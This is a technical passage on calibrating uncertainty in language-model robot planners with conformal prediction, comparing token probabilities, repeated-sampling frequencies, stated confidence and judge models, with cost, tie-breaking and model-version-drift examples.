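Papers use "black-box" for several levels of access. Sun and colleagues treat their models as black boxes but include token probabilities for the two models that return them. Other researchers use the term to mean that only the text is visible. A developer choosing a method has to check which inputs its formula needs.

Token-entropy conformal prediction shows why. Xu and Lu (2025), in *TECP*, describe their method as free of logits and assume no access to the model beyond its outputs. They first define a score that fits this description, based on how many other sampled answers agree in meaning with a given answer. To avoid the cost of grouping answers by meaning, they then replace it with another:

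U(y) = −Σ_t Σ_v p_t(v) log p_t(v)

Here p_t(v) is the probability of token v at position t of the answer y, and the inner sum runs over the whole vocabulary. That sum is the entropy at one position, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability and is zero when one token has all of it. The formula requires the probability of every token at every position, and so access to the logits. Xu and Lu tested the method on six open-weight models, where those probabilities are available.

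With a list of 20 logprobs, a planner can only approximate this score. In the textbook example with four possible next words, the entropy is 1.21, and the two most likely words contribute only 0.73 to that total. Xu and Lu's results do not show how well the approximation would work. A planner with text-only access cannot compute even the approximation.

The formula also sums the entropies without dividing by the number of tokens, so long answers tend to look more uncertain than short ones, as with the sentence scores in KnowNo's comparison. At a 90% target, the prediction sets held on average about nine of the ten answers sampled for each question, and a robot with sets that large would nearly always ask for help.

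### When the model changes behind the API

Calibration assumes that the planner scores new scenes the same way it scored the calibration scenes. A provider can break this assumption by replacing the model, and the robot's software may keep running without an error. Google, for example, automatically sends requests for several older models to newer ones.

| Model requested | Model that answers | Starting |
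|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 8 October 2026 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 8 October 2026 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1 December 2026 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 1 December 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gemini 4 Carbon | 15 December 2026 |

Requests to Gemini 4 Argon will move to another model after it has been available for nine weeks. Google's robotics models have also had short lives. It released Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 on 14 April 2026, shut down version 1.5 sixteen days later, and then announced that version 1.6 would shut down on 31 August. A developer who calibrated a planner on each version would have had to calibrate at least twice that year.

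A replacement model can be just as good and still invalidate the calibration. In the worked example, the right action passed the 0.45 cut-off in eight of the nine calibration scenes. Suppose a new model ranks the actions in the same order, but each score is the square of the old one. Recalibrating would give the same prediction sets as before. With the old cut-off, however, the right action passes in only six of the nine scenes, and neither bowl passes in the bowl scene. If the new scores were higher instead, more wrong actions would pass and the robot would ask more often.

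Some providers let developers fix the model version. OpenAI offers snapshots, which it says keep a model's behaviour consistent. GPT-6 Astra has only one snapshot, named "gpt-6-astra", so developers cannot select a dated version. OpenAI's older interface returns a fingerprint for monitoring changes in its systems. That interface also has a seed setting, meant to make repeated requests give the same answer, but OpenAI never guaranteed identical results and has deprecated the setting.

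A developer can watch for changes in the model by sending it the same few dozen scenes every day and comparing the scores. Logprobs reveal even a small shift quickly. If the API returns only text, the answers vary from run to run, so the developer needs many repetitions to tell a change in the model from chance.

If the model has changed, the developer has to rerun every calibration scene, including the query that writes the candidate actions, because reusing the old model's actions would make the calibration scenes different from new ones. The developer also has to mark the right action in each new list, which is faster if they stored what the user wanted in each scene and not just the letter of the right option.

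### The price of extra calls

Getting a letter probability takes one short reply, while sampling takes a full reasoning text for every answer. At OpenAI's prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, one GPT-6 Astra call with a 1,000-token planner prompt and 500 tokens of reasoning and answer costs 3.5 cents.

| | One call per decision | Twenty calls per decision |
|---|---|---|
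| One decision | $0.035 | $0.70 |
| A task with ten steps | $0.35 | $7 |
| Calibration on 400 single-step scenes | $14 | $280 |

Calibration does not need immediate answers, so a developer can use OpenAI's batch service at half price. Reusing the prompt across calls saves less, because output makes up $0.50 of the $0.70. Some models accept a single request for up to 128 replies, but OpenAI bills for every token in those replies.

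For a robot, delay may matter more than money. Twenty calls in parallel take as long as the slowest one, and if one reply in ten is unusually slow, at least one of the twenty will be slow 88% of the time. A user standing at the counter may find a question from the robot less annoying than the wait. The planner can stop early when its first few answers agree, but it must apply the same stopping rule to the calibration scenes, because the rule is part of how the score is computed.

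## Can the frequency of repeated answers replace probabilities?

A planner with text-only access can still measure how strongly a model favours an action by asking the same question several times and counting the answers. With m runs, the sampling frequency of action y is

score(y) = (number of runs in which the model chose y) / m

As in KnowNo, the planner writes one list of options for the scene. In each run the model picks a letter, and the planner counts it as an answer for the action with that letter. Calibration works as before, except that the planner repeats the m runs in every calibration scene.

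### What varies between runs

Counting helps only if the model can give different answers in different runs, and this variation usually comes from temperature. If the model replies with a letter without reasoning first, then at temperature 1 it draws each letter with the probability given by its logprob, so the frequency is a noisy estimate of that probability. A lower temperature makes the most likely letter appear even more often. Suppose three options have letter probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Twenty runs at temperature 1 give them about 12, 6 and 2 votes, but at temperature 0.25 they get about 19, 1 and 0.

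The planner can also reorder the options before each run, which reduces letter bias without adding queries. With five options and 20 runs, each action can appear four times under each letter.

Changing parts of the prompt, such as the worked examples or instruction wording, shows whether the model's choice depends on details that should not matter. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) averages each option's nonconformity score over several paraphrases of a question. With Qwen3-8B, this gave much smaller prediction sets than a single cut-off or a cumulative score on all five question sets. The method needs option probabilities from the API, but a planner with text-only access could instead count how often the model chooses each option across paraphrases.

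### Ties between counts

Frequencies from ten runs can take only 11 values, so many scenes share a score. Suppose a developer calibrates on 99 scenes with ten runs each, and the model chooses the right action this often:

| Runs that chose the right action | Scenes | Positions in the sorted list | ε that puts the cut-off here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 1–60 | 0.40 or more |
| 9 | 15 | 61–75 | 0.25 to 0.39 |
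| 8 | 10 | 76–85 | 0.15 to 0.24 |
| 5 | 10 | 86–95 | 0.05 to 0.14 |
| 2 | 3 | 96–98 | 0.02 to 0.04 |
| 0 | 1 | 99 | 0.01 |

At ε = 0.1, the recipe sets q̂ to the 90th smallest of the 99 nonconformity scores, since 100 × 0.9 = 90. That score comes from a scene where the right action got five of the ten runs, so q̂ is 0.5 and every action with at least five runs passes. The right action passes in 95 of the 99 calibration scenes, although 90 would have been enough. The sets are larger than necessary because any cut-off includes either all the actions with five runs or none of them.

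Ties also make ε a coarse control. Relaxing the error rate from 5% to 14% doesn't change the sets or the questions, but tightening it from 5% to 4% lowers the cut-off from five runs to two, so the robot asks whenever two actions have at least two runs each.

Frequencies add up to one, so two actions cannot both have more than half of the runs. With ε at 0.15 or above in this example, the cut-off is at least eight runs, so no set holds more than one action. The robot either acts or, if its set is empty, stops without a shortlist.

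### Breaking ties at random

A planner can reach the target exactly by adding a small random number to each score. Angelopoulos and colleagues trace the method, and the proof that it gives exact coverage, to a 2005 book by Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer. In the example it works like this:

1. For each calibration scene, draw a random number between 0 and 0.1 and add it to the nonconformity score. The number is smaller than the step between two counts, so it changes the order only among tied scenes.
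2. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th. It is now the fifth smallest of the ten scores between 0.5 and 0.6, for instance 0.545.
3. In a new scene, add a random number to the nonconformity score of each action and keep the actions that are at or below 0.545.

Actions chosen in six or more runs always pass, and actions chosen in four or fewer never do. An action chosen in five runs passes about 45% of the time. Coverage over new scenes is exactly 90%.

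*Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets* (2026) describes the same idea as a statistical test. In the example, the right action had fewer than five runs in 4 of the 99 scenes and exactly five in 10 of them. For a new action with five runs, the test draws a random number uniformly between 4/100 and 15/100, where the 15 counts the 4 scenes, the 10 ties and the new scene. The planner keeps the action if the number exceeds 0.10, which has a probability of 5/11.

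How the planner draws the random numbers matters when the answers in the bowl scene split five to five. If each action gets its own number, exactly one bowl passes in about half of such scenes, and the robot then microwaves a randomly chosen bowl. If the planner draws one number per scene and adds it to every action, both bowls pass or both fail, so the robot never acts without help. Coverage is the same either way, so a planner should draw one number per scene.

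A developer can also leave ties unbroken and accept the extra coverage. *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction* (2026) compared including all tied answers, including none and choosing at random. The differences in simulated tasks were negligible, though including none sometimes left coverage slightly below the target. The differences were probably small because few scores tied, whereas counts from ten runs tie far more often.

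Randomization also helps researchers compare methods. *Integrating Uncertainty Awareness into Conformalized Quantile Regression* (2023) identifies rounding and ties as the two causes of excess coverage and randomizes its cut-offs so that neither makes one method look worse than another. Without randomization, a comparison of frequencies with letter probabilities is also affected by how often the frequencies tie.

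### Breaking ties with more information

Random numbers separate tied actions without regard to which is more likely to be right. Su, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *API Is Enough*, use other features of the sampled answers instead. Their method, LofreeCP, gives each answer the nonconformity score

N(y) = −F(y) + λ₁ · H − λ₂ · S(y)

F(y) is the sampling frequency. H is the normalized entropy of the scene's answers, −Σ F(a) log F(a) / log m, which is 0 when all runs agree and 1 when all of them differ. S(y) is the similarity in meaning between y and the most common answer, computed from word vectors. This term is omitted when y is the most common answer. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ come from a separate validation set. If the model never produced the right answer to a calibration question, that question's score is infinite.

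The entropy term distinguishes between actions that are equally frequent in different scenes. Suppose ten answers split 5 and 5 in one scene and 5, 2, 1, 1 and 1 in another. The leading action has a frequency of 0.5 in both, but H is 0.30 in the first scene and 0.59 in the second. With λ₁ = 0.5, the nonconformity scores are −0.35 and −0.20, so the leading action in the second scene counts as less certain. The similarity term distinguishes between answers within one scene by favouring those that resemble the most popular one. In the bowl scene, it would favour the metal bowl because the two instructions differ by one word. That would keep the dangerous option on the shortlist, where the user can reject it.

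Su and colleagues tested the parts of the score on the trivia dataset TriviaQA, with 20 runs per question. Frequency alone gave the largest sets and the most excess coverage at every error rate. At an error rate of 20%, the frequency-only sets averaged nearly 6.5 answers, compared with 4.27 for the full score. Adding either of the other two terms to frequency helped, and adding both helped most.

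The LofreeCP paper also compares its method with methods that use the model's probabilities. The table shows average set sizes for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. WebQuestions is a set of questions that people typed into a search engine. Conformal Language Modeling is a more elaborate method that uses the probabilities of whole answers.

| Questions | Error rate | LofreeCP | Single cut-off on probabilities | Conformal Language Modeling |
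|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 20% | 2.19 | 2.25 | 2.29 |
| TriviaQA | 30% | 1.08 | 1.21 | 1.28 |
| TriviaQA | 40% | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| WebQuestions | 35% | 5.33 | 4.61 | 4.54 |
| WebQuestions | 40% | 2.68 | 3.01 | 2.86 |
| WebQuestions | 50% | 1.06 | 1.39 | 1.27 |

LofreeCP did best at loose targets, where its sets were small partly because some were empty. An average set size of 0.75 means that at least a quarter of the questions got an empty set. At the strictest target for each dataset, LofreeCP was barely ahead on TriviaQA and clearly behind on WebQuestions. With another model, WizardLM, it also did worse on TriviaQA at a 25% error rate, with sets of 4.07 answers against 3.01 for Conformal Language Modeling. A planner for a kitchen robot needs strict targets, where the evidence for LofreeCP is weaker.

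The test closest to KnowNo's letter question used 16 MMLU subjects, with 20 runs and an error rate of 20%. LofreeCP gave the smallest sets in nine subjects and tied for the smallest in three. A single cut-off on the probabilities tied for the smallest in three subjects and never gave the smallest sets on its own.

Twenty answers sampled from a model's letter probabilities cannot contain more information than the probabilities themselves, so the gain must come from the added terms and their tuned weights, which the single cut-off lacked. A developer with logprobs can compute the same entropy more precisely from the letter probabilities, with one query. LofreeCP's results therefore support adding such terms to any score, but they are weak evidence that counting answers works better than using probabilities.

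### Are 9,604 runs necessary?

Su and colleagues also prove a lemma about why a planner cannot simply estimate probabilities by counting repeated answers. To be within one percentage point of the true probability with 95% confidence, it would need at least 9,604 runs. The arithmetic is right, since the margin of error of a frequency over m runs is at most 1.96 × 0.5 / √m, and setting this to 0.01 gives m = 98² = 9,604. At 3.5 cents a call, one decision by GPT-6 Astra would cost $336. The 9,604 runs are for the worst case, a probability of one half, and a probability of 0.95 needs about 1,825.

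A conformal planner doesn't need that much precision. Coverage holds for any score, and *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (2024) proves this specifically for scores with random noise. Set size depends on how the score ranks actions, and a rough estimate often ranks them correctly. Su and colleagues make the same point and use 10 to 40 runs.

Noise still costs something. Take the kitchen in which the two actions have probabilities 0.95 and 0.05 in easy scenes and 0.55 and 0.45 in ambiguous ones. If the cut-off stays at a quarter of the runs, the robot asks this often:

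| Runs | Votes needed to pass | Asks in ambiguous scenes | Asks in easy scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 61% | 2% |
| 10 | 3 | 87% | 1% |
| 20 | 5 | 98% | 0.3% |
| Exact probabilities | – | 100% | 0% |

Twenty runs nearly match exact probabilities here because the cut-off is far from every probability. If two actions have probabilities close to the cut-off, twenty runs cannot reliably tell them apart, though confusing two nearly equal actions does little harm. Su and colleagues found that more runs generally gave smaller sets, except at an error rate of 20%, where 15 runs did worse than 10.

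Strict targets require more runs because the planner must detect actions that the model rarely chooses. To have a 95% chance of seeing an action at least once, the planner needs 29 runs if the action has probability 0.10, 59 if it has 0.05 and 149 if it has 0.02. The number of runs needed therefore depends mainly on how low the planner's cut-off must be.

### KnowNo's Ensemble Set

KnowNo's simulated block-and-bowl tests show this limit on a robot task. One competing method, Ensemble Set, prompted the model 20 times to choose an option, each time with a new random selection of worked examples. It scored each option by how often the model chose it, then applied Simple Set's uncalibrated rule of adding options until their total score passed the target.

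Ren and colleagues found that Ensemble Set achieved high success with little human help at looser targets. But its success rate stopped rising at a certain level of help, however strict the target. In some scenes the model never chose the right option in 20 runs, so that option's frequency was zero. The frequencies of the chosen options already add up to 1, so the rule does not add an option with zero votes.

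The method also took 20 times as much computation as the others. Ren and colleagues left it out of their tests on real robots, where planning over several steps would have multiplied the computation again. They suggested that future work combine its frequencies with conformal prediction. Calibration would restore the guarantee, but if too many right options got zero votes, the cut-off would fall to zero, as it does when letters are missing.

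### Results on newer models

Later experiments with sampling frequencies mostly use exam questions. Yang and Liu (2025), in *Conformal Sets in Multiple-Choice Question Answering under Black-Box Settings*, drew 20 one-letter answers per question from six open models and computed the entropy of the frequencies. They compared it with the entropy of the model's own letter probabilities by measuring how often each entropy was lower for a correctly answered question than for a wrongly answered one, where 0.5 is chance.

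| Question set | Entropy of probabilities | Entropy of frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.661 | 0.673 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder) | 0.654 | 0.658 |
| MedMCQA (medicine) | 0.618 | 0.626 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 0.599 | 0.598 |

Frequencies and probabilities perform almost equally well, as one would expect of a sample and the distribution it is drawn from. Yang and Liu counted a question as correct if the most frequent answer was right, which may explain the small lead for frequencies. Entropy gives one number per question and does not rank the options, so the result is more relevant to whether a planner should ask than to what it should put on the shortlist.

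*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) compares three scores on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, using the same ten runs per question and a 90% coverage target. The rank score is an answer's position when answers are ordered from most to least frequent. The cumulative score adds up the frequencies, starting with the most frequent answer, and includes a random term. Each table cell gives coverage and average set size. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

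| Model and test | Rank | Frequency | Cumulative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, GSM8K | 95.6% / 1.00 | 91.4% / 1.00 | 90.8% / 1.15 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, GSM8K | 96.0% / 1.35 | 92.4% / 1.02 | 89.4% / 1.61 |
| GPT-4.1, MMLU | 98.0% / 1.11 | 100% / 1.13 | 100% / 1.13 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, MMLU | 94.0% / 1.17 | 100% / 1.20 | 100% / 1.20 |

The MMLU coverage figures in the score comparison are probably too high. In the main results, GPT-4.1's coverage on the same benchmark is 83.8%, because the model never produced the right answer to about 15% of the questions. The comparison seems to treat those questions differently, so its figures are more useful for comparing the scores than as absolute values.

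Mouzouni prefers the rank score because it kept coverage furthest above the target on GSM8K. It has a serious drawback for a planner, because it does not record whether the runs split nine to one or six to four. The robot never asks if the cut-off is rank 1, and asks whenever a single run disagrees with the others if it is rank 2. When Mouzouni split the GSM8K questions at random 100 times, GPT-4.1-nano's cut-off was rank 1 in 82% of the splits and rank 2 in the rest. With a cut-off that varied like this, a planner would ask either never or at every disagreement, depending on which scenes the developer happened to label. Plain frequency avoids this problem and gave much smaller sets in the same test, 1.02 against 1.35 for rank.

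The random term made the cumulative score worse on GSM8K. *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* (2026) argues that calibration guarantees coverage with or without this term and that the term's practical use is to break ties.

A developer with access to a model's weights can break ties using the model's internal information. Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, averaged each answer's frequency with a measure of how much the question reduced the model's uncertainty about that answer at each layer. On MedMCQA, this reduced average set size by about 4% compared with the strongest method that used only outputs. On MMLU-Pro, where the calibration and test questions came from different subjects, the reduction was 17%. They drew 20 answers per question when there were four options and 50 when there were ten, and drawing more answers for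 more options is also sensible for planners with long lists of actions. LofreeCP's score is still used when only the model's text is available, and *Conformal Feedback Alignment* (2026) adopts it for models that do not reveal token probabilities.

### When every run gives the same answer

Mouzouni's results also show that a capable model rarely gives different answers to the same question. In the main MMLU test of GPT-4.1, the prediction set held the two most common answers from ten runs, or the only answer if all ten agreed. Its average size was 1.11, so all ten runs gave the same answer on 89% of the questions. The most common answer was wrong on about 20% of the questions, so on at least 9% the model gave the same wrong answer ten times.

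Mouzouni shows that when a model is more likely to give a particular wrong answer than the right one, repeating the question makes the wrong answer look more certain. In the drawer scene from the KnowNo experiments, a model biased towards top drawers may choose the top one in all 20 runs, whatever the user wants.

Suppose a planner's model gives the same answer every time it is run on a scene, and that answer is right in 80 of the 99 calibration scenes and wrong in the other 19. At ε = 0.2, the cut-off frequency is 1 and the robot never asks for help. At ε = 0.1, the cut-off is 0, so every option passes and the robot asks in every scene. Breaking the ties with one random number per scene brings coverage to exactly 90%, but the robot then asks in a random half of all scenes, whether they are easy or hard. Letter probabilities that have collapsed onto one option can still be ranked by their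 very small values, whereas options with a frequency of zero are all tied.

This problem is likely to be common with the models developers use now. Many tuned models put nearly all their probability on one letter, as Müller and colleagues found, and models that reason first often settle on one option before they answer. Developers can no longer always raise the temperature, since GPT-6 Astra does not accept the setting and some Gemini models ignore it. The planner can still vary the option order, the worked examples and the wording of the instruction.

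If all runs agree in most scenes, the planner can at least save money by stopping early. Coverage still holds if the stopping rule uses only the scene and the model's answers, not the correct answer. Mouzouni reports that such a rule cut the average number of runs from 20 to about 10 without changing coverage or set size. But the rule as stated in the paper cannot have produced this saving, because until the 20th run it requires the most common answer to lead by more than 100% of the runs, which is impossible even when they all agree. A developer would have to choose a simpler rule, such as stopping when the first five answers match.

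Before paying for a full calibration, a developer can test whether the runs vary enough to be useful. The test needs no labels, only a few dozen scenes with ten runs each. With GPT-6 Astra, 30 scenes would cost about $10.50. If all ten runs agree on nearly every scene, even with reordered options and reworded instructions, sampling frequency will vary too little to be of much use for calibration.

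## Can a model's own statement of confidence serve as the score?

Estimating confidence from sampling frequency takes many calls, and a capable model often gives the same answer in all of them. A planner can instead ask the model to state its confidence, which takes one short reply and works with text-only access. But the reply may cover only the action the model picks, and conformal calibration needs a number for every candidate.

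### Four ways of asking

In the bowl scene, with five options on the list, a planner could ask for a confidence in four ways:

| Question | Example of a reply | Score for each candidate? | Queries for five options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which action is right, and how confident are you? | "Plastic bowl, 80%" | no, only for the chosen action | 1 |
| How likely is each option? | "Plastic bowl 60%, metal bowl 35%, the rest 5%" | yes | 1 |
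| Is this action what the user wants? (self-evaluation) | "Yes", or the probability of "Yes" | yes, if the planner asks about each action | 5 |
| The same question, put to a second model (a judge) | "4 out of 5" | yes, if the judge marks each action | 5, or 1 if it marks them all together |

Calibration requires the right action's score in every labelled scene, including those where the model chose another action. In a new scene, the planner has to compare every candidate's score with the cut-off. If the model gives a percentage only for its chosen action, some of the scores needed for both steps are missing.

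If the percentages must add up to 100, we are also assuming that only one option is right, as we do with the letter question. Self-evaluation allows more than one right option, so two trays that are both safe for baking can both score 0.95.

### Extending a single percentage

The simplest way to score the options the model didn't rate is to divide the remaining confidence equally among them. If the model states confidence c in its chosen action and there are K options, each of the others scores (1 − c)/(K − 1). With two options, this matches the confidence the model would have stated for the other one, provided its percentages add up to 100. With five, "plastic bowl, 80%" gives 0.05 to each of the other four, so the metal bowl gets the same score as the landfill bin.

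If calibration sets the cut-off at 0.04, the other four options pass whenever c is 84% or less, so the robot either acts or reads out the whole list. This may not be a serious drawback. Wang, Sun and Dobriban tested a rule that admits either the top option or every option, and on exam questions it produced fewer sets with multiple options than the single cut-off did. Such a rule needs only one percentage, but the user hears the full list whenever the robot doesn't act.

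To get a shortlist of several actions, a developer can remove the chosen action and ask again. If the model then picks the metal bowl with 90% confidence, the bowl's score is 90% of the 0.20 left over from the first choice, or 0.18. Each further option requires another query.

*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) does without a shortlist. It sets a threshold on the model's stated confidence in its chosen answer to a multiple-choice question and passes questions below the threshold to a person. Its certificate applies to the error rate among the questions the model answers alone, not to coverage. If a robot acts alone in 50 of 100 scenes and is wrong in 5 of them, its error rate is 10% among the scenes where it acts alone but 5% over all scenes.

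### From P(True) to stated percentages

Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had a model answer a question and then classify its own answer as true or false. They used the probability of "True" as the confidence score, so the method requires logprobs.

In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked models to state the probability that their answers were correct. These stated probabilities were often better calibrated than the models' token probabilities. Asking for several guesses, with a probability for each, reduced overconfidence.

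*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared prompting methods such as step-by-step reasoning and having the model assess its earlier answer in a second chat. Stated confidence was often too high, and its reliability depended on the model's size.

### Round numbers near the top

Newer models still have this problem. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to state their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100 after each answer to exam questions, school mathematics problems and questions about common misconceptions. In the table, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

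| Model | Most common value | Share of the three most common values | Different values used | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 (42% of answers) | 85% | 21 | 0.88 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 (36%) | 78% | 28 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 (51%) | 89% | 19 | 0.82 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 (39%) | 82% | 24 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 (68%) | 92% | 17 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 (56%) | 90% | 15 | 0.74 |

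Stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but even a stated confidence of 100 is unreliable. When Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100, it was right only 79% of the time, and these errors made up about 14% of all its answers. If a planner's model did the same, every other option would score zero whenever it stated 100, so the right action would score zero in about 14% of scenes. At a target of 90%, the cut-off would fall to zero and the robot would ask for help in every scene. At a target of 80%, the score would still work.

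Changing the confidence scale helps a little. Dai and Wang tried ranges from 0–5 to 0–100 and found that 0–20 worked best for every model. They scored stated confidence by the share of the task's available information it captured, where 1 means all of it. Moving from the usual scale to 0–20 raised GPT-5.2's score from 0.92 to 0.95 and Llama 4 Maverick's from 0.82 to 0.89. Raising the lower end to 60 left the answers bunched near the top, and the models tended to give round numbers even on unusual ranges such as 0–73.

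### Good ranking, about six usable levels

A score that takes only a few values gives a developer few places to put the cut-off. Sun and colleagues measured this limit for yes/no questions by testing nine models on reading questions (BoolQ), biomedical questions (PubMedQA) and pairs of sentences where the model judges whether one follows from the other (MNLI). Two of the 27 model-dataset pairs produced too many malformed replies, which left 25.

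They first converted each stated confidence into a probability of "yes", so a "no" with 95% confidence became 0.05. They then compared seven ways of building a score. In some, they asked the model ten narrower questions, such as whether two sentences share most of their words. In others, they asked the original question in ten different wordings.

| Score | Queries | How the score combines the replies |
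|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | no combination, only the conversion |
| Narrower questions, averaged | 10 | simple mean |
| Narrower questions, weighted | 10 | logistic regression learns a weight for each question |
| Narrower questions, weighted and rescaled | 10 | the same, followed by temperature scaling |
| Rewordings, averaged | 10 | simple mean |
| Rewordings, weighted | 10 | logistic regression |
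| Best three narrower questions | 3 | chosen in hindsight, as an upper limit and not a usable method |

The single stated number ranked cases well. On a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect, it averaged 0.80 across the 25 pairs, though the weakest models scored about 0.41. But it had a median of only six levels at which a threshold could be set, and in the median pair 58% of cases shared the most common level. GPT-5 nano gave nearly the same confidence every time, which left one level.

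Asking for confidence scores to three decimals worsened the ranking in all six pairs tested. For GPT-4o mini on the biomedical questions, the area under the precision-recall curve, a ranking measure on which 1 is perfect, fell from 0.936 to 0.580. Adding random noise to the stated scores created more levels but did not increase the share of cases the model could handle alone in 17 of 18 pairs. Breaking ties at random in a planner has the same weakness.

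Asking ten narrower questions and weighting and rescaling the answers raised the median number of score levels from 6 to 228 and cut the largest group of tied cases from 58% to 3%. But the weighted narrower questions ranked cases better than the single stated confidence in only 4 of the 25 pairs, and the weighted rewordings did so in 9.

The gains were mostly in weak models. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on the sentence pairs, weighted rewordings raised the ranking measure from 0.80 to 0.95. Models that were already more than about 90% accurate lost 0.048 on average. For GPT-4.1 mini on the reading questions, the narrower questions lowered the measure from 0.976 to 0.772, while the rewordings still reached 0.961.

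Simple averaging is risky. On the sentence pairs, averaging the answers to the narrower questions gave 0.46 and weighting them gave 0.91, because a high answer to some of those questions counts against "yes". Even the rewordings needed weights on these pairs, where averaging gave 0.59 and weighting gave 0.95. A planner would have to learn such weights on scenes it does not use for calibration.

This evidence comes from yes/no classification, not planning. It applies most directly to a planner that self-evaluates its options one by one, since each query is a yes/no question. Ten queries for each of five options would take 50 calls per decision, or $1.75 with GPT-6 Astra at the 3.5 cents per call estimated earlier. If the planner's model is strong, the extra calls would probably give finer control over the cut-off but no better ranking.

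### A percentage for every option

Asking for a single confidence number lets the model consider only the answer it already prefers, as *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) points out. Asking about every option addresses this and gives conformal calibration all the scores it needs from one query. In *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, Wang, Ma and Liu (2025) prompted models to list the possible answers with probabilities that add up to 1. They compared this with one stated confidence and with two guesses, each with a probability. The table gives AUROC and calibration error, averaged over three sets of difficult multiple-choice questions.

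| Model | One percentage | Two guesses | Every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.658 / 0.425 | 0.655 / 0.393 | 0.670 / 0.202 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.656 / 0.313 | 0.645 / 0.302 | 0.680 / 0.171 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.648 / 0.263 | 0.734 / 0.178 | 0.760 / 0.136 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.689 / 0.241 | 0.707 / 0.195 | 0.733 / 0.143 |

Much of the improvement is in calibration error, and that alone may not change a planner's prediction sets. The larger models' better AUROC matters more because it means their confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones across questions. But AUROC here uses only the top answer's probability. A planner also needs the second bowl to score high in ambiguous scenes and low in clear ones, which these figures do not measure.

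The requirement that the numbers add up to 1 accounts for part of the gain. Without it, GPT-4.1's AUROC fell from 0.760 to 0.680. Dividing the numbers by their sum afterwards raised it to 0.750. On open-ended questions, the prompt also included "None of the above" for the remaining probability, and removing that option lowered AUROC from 0.718 to 0.688. KnowNo's fifth option, "an option not listed here", serves the same purpose.

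A developer can also rescale the full list of stated probabilities. *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models* (2024) estimates the raw scores that would have produced them, then applies temperature scaling. With three or more options, this can change how actions rank across scenes, and therefore the prediction sets. The estimate uses logarithms, so any stated 0% must first be replaced with a small positive number.

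### Adding the model's record on similar questions

A developer can also feed a stated probability into Mbacke and colleagues' classifier, which combines it with the model's record on the 20 most similar labelled questions. The classifier is either a logistic regression or a random forest.

The table shows AUROC for GPT-4.1. The last column still uses the record on similar questions but replaces the stated probability with measures of how much 20 additional sampled answers differ in meaning.

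| Questions | Stated probability | Stated probability and record | Extra answers and record |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (five options) | 0.743 | 0.747 | 0.770 |
| SciQ (science, four options) | 0.895 | 0.894 | 0.911 |
| Natural Questions (web searches) | 0.715 | 0.735 | 0.774 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.632 | 0.667 | 0.782 |

The record on similar questions helped in 11 of the 12 combinations of GPT-4.1 model and dataset, but usually by only one or two hundredths. The larger gains came with the 20 extra answers, which require as much sampling as the sampling-frequency score. On CommonsenseQA, whose format is closest to KnowNo's, the one-call version gained almost nothing with GPT-4.1.

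The classifier corrected overconfidence much more clearly. On the web-search questions, it cut GPT-4.1's calibration error from 0.322 to 0.025 without the extra answers. Temperature scaling alone did better, reaching 0.016, and applying it to a single stated number cannot change any prediction set.

The method estimates whether a single answer is right, so a planner would have to run it on every candidate action, and each candidate in the training scenes would need to be labelled right or wrong. The method also needs enough labelled cases to find close matches. Mbacke and colleagues started with 4,326 to 10,000 questions per dataset, whereas a planner with a few hundred scenes would often find none similar to a new scene.

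### A second model as judge

A judge model can score every candidate action. It also lets a developer keep a planner that returns only text and choose a judge that returns logprobs.

Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*, applied conformal prediction to three judges that handle both images and text. The judges marked answers to questions about images on a scale of 1 to 5, and calibration turned the probabilities of the five marks into a range that contained the human mark about 90% of the time. The ranges averaged between 2.85 and 3.13 points wide, out of a maximum of 4, so they ruled out very little.

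This result is less discouraging than it looks, because a conformal planner needs the order of the actions, not their absolute marks. But the order was only moderately good, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.46 with the human marks. All three judges also marked poor answers too generously, often near 3, which in a planner would push wrong actions towards the cut-off. Some of the width of the ranges came from the human marks, since the same judge and method gave ranges 4.5 times narrower on a captioning test where several people had marked each item.

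Gemini 2.5 Flash assigned a probability above 0.99 to a single mark in 83% of cases, yet its ranges were the narrowest of the three, because the tiny probabilities of the other marks still carried information. A judge that returns only text would lose this information and offer at most five levels.

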